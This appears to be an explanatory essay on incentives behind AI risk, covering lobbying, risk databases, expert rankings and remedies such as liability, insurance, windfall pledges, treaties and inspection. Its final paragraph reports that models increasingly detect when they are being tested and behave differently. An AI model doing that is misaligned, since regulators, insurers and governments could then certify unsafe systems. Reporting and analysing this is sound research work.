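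Suppose an executive would make money by warning about AI. He always warns if he fears it, and has a three-quarters chance of warning if he doesn't. The chance that he warns is then 90% if the danger is real (a 60% chance that he is afraid, plus three-quarters of the remaining 40%) and 80% if it isn't (20% plus three-quarters of 80%). An employee who would lose her shares by speaking out warns only if she is afraid, and even then has only a one-in-ten chance of doing so. The table also includes an executive who profits from reassuring people and is as willing to mislead them as the first executive.

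| Speaker | Chance of speaking if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits by warning | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Employee who gives up shares to warn | 6% | 2% | 25% |
| Executive who profits by reassuring | 85% | 95% | 9% |

The executive's warning barely changes your estimate, and the employee's raises it a good deal. A larger sacrifice would not raise it above 25%, though, because it would prove only that she is afraid, and she could still be wrong. Her resignation is also weaker evidence if you would have heard about anyone who resigned. In a company with 1,000 such employees, about 20 would speak out even if there were no danger, compared with 60 if there were.

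By this test, the warnings in Anthropic's share-sale papers count for little. American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, so lawyers have reason to include even remote ones. Coxon's resignation counts for more because it cost him shares. The anonymous survey answers also count for something, because the researchers had little to gain from them. Reassurance from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on should be treated as sceptically as warnings from people who profit by them. For example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI.

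### Who shapes the rules

A person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit his company. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could kill everyone, yet the Los Angeles Times article quotes him saying that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will". He complains that they will use the alarm to avoid strict rules.

The companies' choice of inspectors gives him some support. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, says the companies promise to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for an independent evaluator, so he too has an interest in how audits work, but his description fits what Amodei and Altman promised in September.

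OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that month. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed four California bills in an essay quoted in Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it," he wrote. This shows that OpenAI wanted to influence the rules, as any company would, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted them to be strong or weak.

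Earlier lobbying gives a better idea of whether the warnings are made for profit. In 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have spared nearly all start-ups, so it was a poor way to keep them out of the market.

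Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and legislators made several of them. One removed the state attorney general's power to sue a company for careless safety practices before they had caused a catastrophe. Penalties that come only after a catastrophe do nothing to prevent one that would leave no courts to impose them. After the changes, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

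In these cases the large companies mostly tried to lighten the rules. Venkatesh would expect this from owners who resist efforts to correct an externality, and it is nearly the opposite of exaggerating a danger to get burdensome rules passed.

The companies' political spending doesn't suggest a common plan either. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

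## How the ranking of causes shapes lists of risks and proposed remedies

People who want stricter rules for AI have to decide what the rules should change. If profit is the main cause of the danger, it makes sense to charge companies for the harm they risk causing. If rivalry is the main cause, it makes more sense to let them slow down together. Published lists of AI risks can influence that choice, because their compilers want companies and officials to use them as checklists. But some lists include motives among the risks, and others don't.

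### Where incentives appear on the lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts them into 24 categories. One category, "competitive dynamics", covers companies and states that release unsafe systems because they are racing for "strategic or economic advantage". Its longer description mentions developers who put profit ahead of society, companies that cut corners to stay ahead, and countries in an arms race. The category therefore combines the profit incentive with competitive pressure on firms and on states, although a measure that works against one of these may do nothing about the others.

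The repository also classifies risks by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. It doesn't record why the human acted. A company that released an unsafe model to please investors would get the same code as an army that did so to get ahead of an enemy.

In the documents reviewed by Slattery and colleagues, competitive dynamics appears in 21% of the documents but accounts for only 1% of the risks. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones appear in 49% and account for 7%. These figures measure how often writers mention a danger, and the review did not try to measure how likely or severe each one is. The low count for competitive dynamics also has an innocent explanation, because a writer can list dozens of things an AI system might do but needs only one entry for its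 developers' haste.

Other accounts treat competition as a condition that makes other dangers worse, rather than as a separate way for humanity to die. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it often acts by affecting things such as how thoroughly developers test a system and when they release it. Competition need not reduce safety, because liability or demand for reliable systems can change what is profitable.

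More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It does not treat incentives as a separate category, but discusses them in the chapter on managing risk under "market failures", one of four kinds of obstacle. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a country may face the same trade-off. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which of these problems governments should tackle first.

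Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what models can do, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and not to the company's reasons for building them. But it does treat competition as a reason to relax a safeguard. Since February 2026, Anthropic has not committed itself to pausing if it lacks a significant lead.

Competition can also affect a framework through how a company measures risk. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose existing models carry a 1% chance of disaster, and every company allows itself to add half a percentage point. If one company releases a model that raises the chance to 1.5%, a rival can then release one that raises it to 2%. Eight releases that each follow the rule would bring the chance to 5%.

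How a list of risks treats competition affects what people conclude from it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people lose control of AI, and that it would be 4% without competition to build it. A list that puts loss of control at 10% and competition at 6% appears to show a total risk of 16%, but the 6% is already part of the 10%. A list that leaves out competition doesn't show that ending it would remove more than half the risk.

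### What experts rank highest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess the 24 categories in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which can fall far short of extinction. The experts answered once assuming that nobody took new precautions, and again assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones.

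| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics shares first place for severity, but the order means little because the margins of error overlap. The range for its chance of catastrophe is 12.0% to 21.6%, and the range for power centralisation is 12.1% to 24.8%. When the experts could each name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, power centralisation came second and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

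In the experts' estimates, precautions reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. The experts may think it is easier to reduce competition than to take power away from whoever has it. One of them called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also well placed to capture its benefits. However, different experts rated different risks and probably had different precautions in mind. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which precautions would work.

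The probabilities are probably less reliable than the comparisons. Specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and the people who worry most may be the most willing to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a much larger disaster.

The survey can't show whether the experts blame profit or rivalry, because its list has no separate entry for profit. The nearest evidence comes from a question about responsibility. The experts thought AI developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with nearly every risk, and users and the general public were most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that air travel has the same division between engineers and passengers. Aviation has compulsory standards, enforcement and liability to make engineers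 careful, whereas similar arrangements for AI are new or missing.

### Making companies pay for the danger

If profit is the main cause, the natural remedy is to make dangerous choices less profitable. Liability does this by making a company pay for the harm it causes, up to the limit of what it owns. But Bengio and colleagues warn that it may be hard to trace harm from AI to a particular design choice. The developer, the firm that built a product on the model, the business that used the product and the individual user may all share the blame.

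Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason to concentrate on the developer. In his model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates. Tsoy models harms such as misinformation and misuse, so his results are only indirect evidence about extinction.

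Trout wants governments to make the largest AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or charge it more for being careless, so the company pays for the danger before anything goes wrong. Suppose a policy covers $20 billion of damage, and an accident that would use all of it has a 1% chance of happening each year. A premium covering only the expected claims would be $200 million a year. If a precaution costing $50 million halved the chance of an accident, the premium would fall by $100 million, and the company would have a good reason to take the precaution.

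This depends on the insurer noticing that the company is being careful. If the premium stayed the same, the company would save nothing by being careful, because someone else would pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's inspections and prices reduce the risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

Trout thinks an insurer could correct several mistakes that AI companies have an incentive to make. Safety research is expensive up front and helps rivals who didn't pay for it. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but the company responsible would bear only part of that loss. An insurer that covered all the leading developers would benefit from research that any of them could use, and would lose money from an accident at any of them.

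But insurers compete too, and some have charged too little to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. Trout therefore proposes a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, covering only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by one company and covering only that company. An anonymous expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey also suggested that developers form a mutual and police one another through it. That expert may have been Trout, who is a listed co-author of the survey, since many of the co-authors answered it.

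Compulsory insurance leaves in place the limit on what a company can lose. If the accident in the example would do $100 trillion of harm, the premium for $20 billion of cover would still be $200 million. The insurer's inspections might also prevent the larger disaster, but the insurer would have no extra financial reason to try, because it would pay at most $20 billion.

### Reducing the prize or changing the owner

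A windfall commitment makes success less valuable instead of making failure more expensive. A company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can show when this would help. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leading firm could choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose both firms promise to give a share w of the prize to the public. The follower will then overtake only if

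(s − Δ)(1 − w) > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ(1 − w)/(e − w)

as long as w is smaller than e. If the firms promise 10%, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. If the money went to the losing firm instead, the chance would fall to 10%, because the follower would have much less reason to overtake.

When enmity is 1, however, the safety level stays at 0.2 whatever share the winner gives to the public. The winner's generosity to other people will not reassure a rival who thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Windfall commitments may therefore suit companies better than states that fear conquest. A company can also abandon its promise. In 2025, OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns, which had worked in a similar way.

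Public ownership would remove private shareholders. State oil companies show that governments can want the money too, but a government could at least choose to give up revenue without shareholders suing or selling the company. A government could also start its own developer without taking over the private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances, but in their model an ordinary extra competitor makes the race more dangerous.

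### Letting rivals slow down together

Making each company pay for the harm it causes may not stop a race. Liability mainly addresses the danger a company imposes on others, while an agreement to slow down addresses the competition to be first. That competition was the larger source of pressure in Gan's main example, so an agreement would achieve more than liability there, though the example leaves out harm to the public.

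A pacing agreement would have to define what counts as going too fast, include a way to detect cheating, and set a penalty large enough to deter it. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of these in 2026, when they paused some of their training after accidents. Even if companies agreed on terms, competition law could block the agreement, because courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. Governments could exempt an agreement about training while still forbidding the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers.

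*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that AI companies coordinate their safety research. Joint research would help with one of the problems Trout describes, since the companies that benefit would share the cost. It is easier to agree on than a slower pace because no company has to give up a lead, but for the same reason it does little to make any of them slow down.

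Mergers would reduce the number of companies in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation also improves welfare in some circumstances, because when resources are split among more firms, those firms shift them from safety to speed. But in Polborn's earlier model two rivals are the worst case, so merging five companies into two would make the race more dangerous, and only a merger into one would end it. A regulator would need to know which model was more accurate before approving a merger on safety grounds.

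### Restraining governments and powerful groups

None of these measures would satisfy someone who thinks states are the main danger, because rules for companies may not reach a secret military project. The European Union's AI law, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. They would prioritise a treaty limiting what governments build, along with each country's own limits on its programmes. A legislature could require the armed forces to get its approval before training a system above a certain size, or give independent inspectors access to military laboratories.

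The 1972 treaty on biological weapons provided for no regular inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing it. A country can also stop on its own, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969, but this gives it no assurance that others have stopped. Bengio and colleagues add that international agreements have drawbacks even when countries keep them. Governments lose some control over their own laws and have less room to try different approaches, and negotiations may take years. AI improves from month to month, so a treaty that took five years to negotiate might regulate technology no longer in use.

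Kemp blames secretive and unchecked power, so he cares less about whether a company or a government is in charge than about whether anyone can overrule it. He proposes wider control, for example through citizens' juries. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that AI could make such control harder to keep. Rulers and employers have always needed other people to work for them, buy from them and accept their authority. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI replaces the workers, strikes lose their force, and some of the other checks may weaken too. Better safety testing would not solve this problem, which Saeri and colleagues think is a matter for competition policy, labour protection and government.

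If the technology itself is the main danger, the remedy is to stop building it, whoever owns it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt for this reason. Saeri and colleagues don't propose one, but they mention a moratorium on frontier development as a possible response to a catastrophic risk that cannot be reduced. Their experts gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions in place. Saeri and colleagues say that under many risk management systems, even 10% over five years would be intolerable.

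### Where the remedies conflict

Each remedy can make worse a danger that someone else ranks higher.

| Supposed main cause | Remedy | What the remedy could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Public ownership | Military use and secrecy |
| Competition | Mergers | Concentration of power |
| States | Treaties | The advantage of a country that cheats |
| Concentrated power | Breaking up large companies | The race, by adding competitors |
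| The technology itself | A worldwide halt | The power of whoever enforces it |

Mergers show most clearly how the ranking of causes affects whether something is listed as a risk or a remedy. A single AI company could spend years on safety because it would have no rivals to race. But it could also charge whatever it liked, and a government that wanted to control AI would have only one company to take over. If Tsoy is right, mergers among the firms that build products on AI models might also reduce spending on safety, because competition makes those firms spend more on it.

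Public ownership would free an AI developer from investors who want a quick return, but put it under ministers who might want weapons. In Polborn's model, the player with the largest prize determines the level of danger for everyone. Nationalising an AI company would therefore make the race safer only if the government cared less about winning than the shareholders did. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the developer out of the defence ministry and publishing the developer's safety tests, but both safeguards would be hard to maintain in a war.

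A halt to AI development would need someone to find and close illegal projects in every country. People who fear a permanent world dictatorship, as Caplan does, have reason to worry about an authority with that much power. Supporters of a halt can reply that inspectors who count computer chips need far less power than a world government, though this reply is weaker if the inspectors can also call in air strikes.

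### Measures that several rankings support

Outside inspection of AI developers is probably the best example of a measure that makes sense whichever cause is ranked first. A court needs evidence of what a company did, and an insurer needs it to set a premium. Companies or countries that agree to slow down need to know that the others are doing so. Citizens can't control a project they have never heard of, and a halt would fail if nobody could find the people breaking it.

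Developers now have most of this information. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often keep their training data and internal test results private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. Several governments, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, have called for or begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection is particularly useful against concealment because it doesn't require an inspector to know where to look. For people who fear states, these measures matter only if they also cover government laboratories.

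Inspection can backfire if it shows rivals too much. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities, because a team that is slightly behind can see that sacrificing a little safety would put it ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can respond over time and punish each other for speeding up, so restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. Inspectors might support restraint without making the race more dangerous by confirming that a company had kept its promises while revealing little about how advanced its systems were.

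Liability also has wider support than its connection with profit suggests. In Tan's model, rivals ignore the size of a disaster because they expect to suffer the same loss whoever causes it. Liability makes the one who caused it pay more. In the example with a 30% chance of disaster, deploying first brought an expected gain of 7. If the company responsible also had to pay 50 in damages, its expected payment would be 15, more than the gain, so it would do better to wait. The same law would apply to its competitors, so none of them would fall behind by obeying it. But this works only if courts survive the disaster and can enforce the law against all the rivals, which excludes most foreign governments.

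A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run could act before a disaster, whether the company was greedy or hurried. This power would also allow a temporary halt if the technology proved as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. People who fear concentrated power would find it reassuring only if someone outside the government could challenge the regulator's decisions.

All of these measures depend on tests that do not yet work very well. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. An inspector could therefore honestly report that an unsafe system had passed every test, and a regulator, an insurer and a foreign government might all rely on that report.
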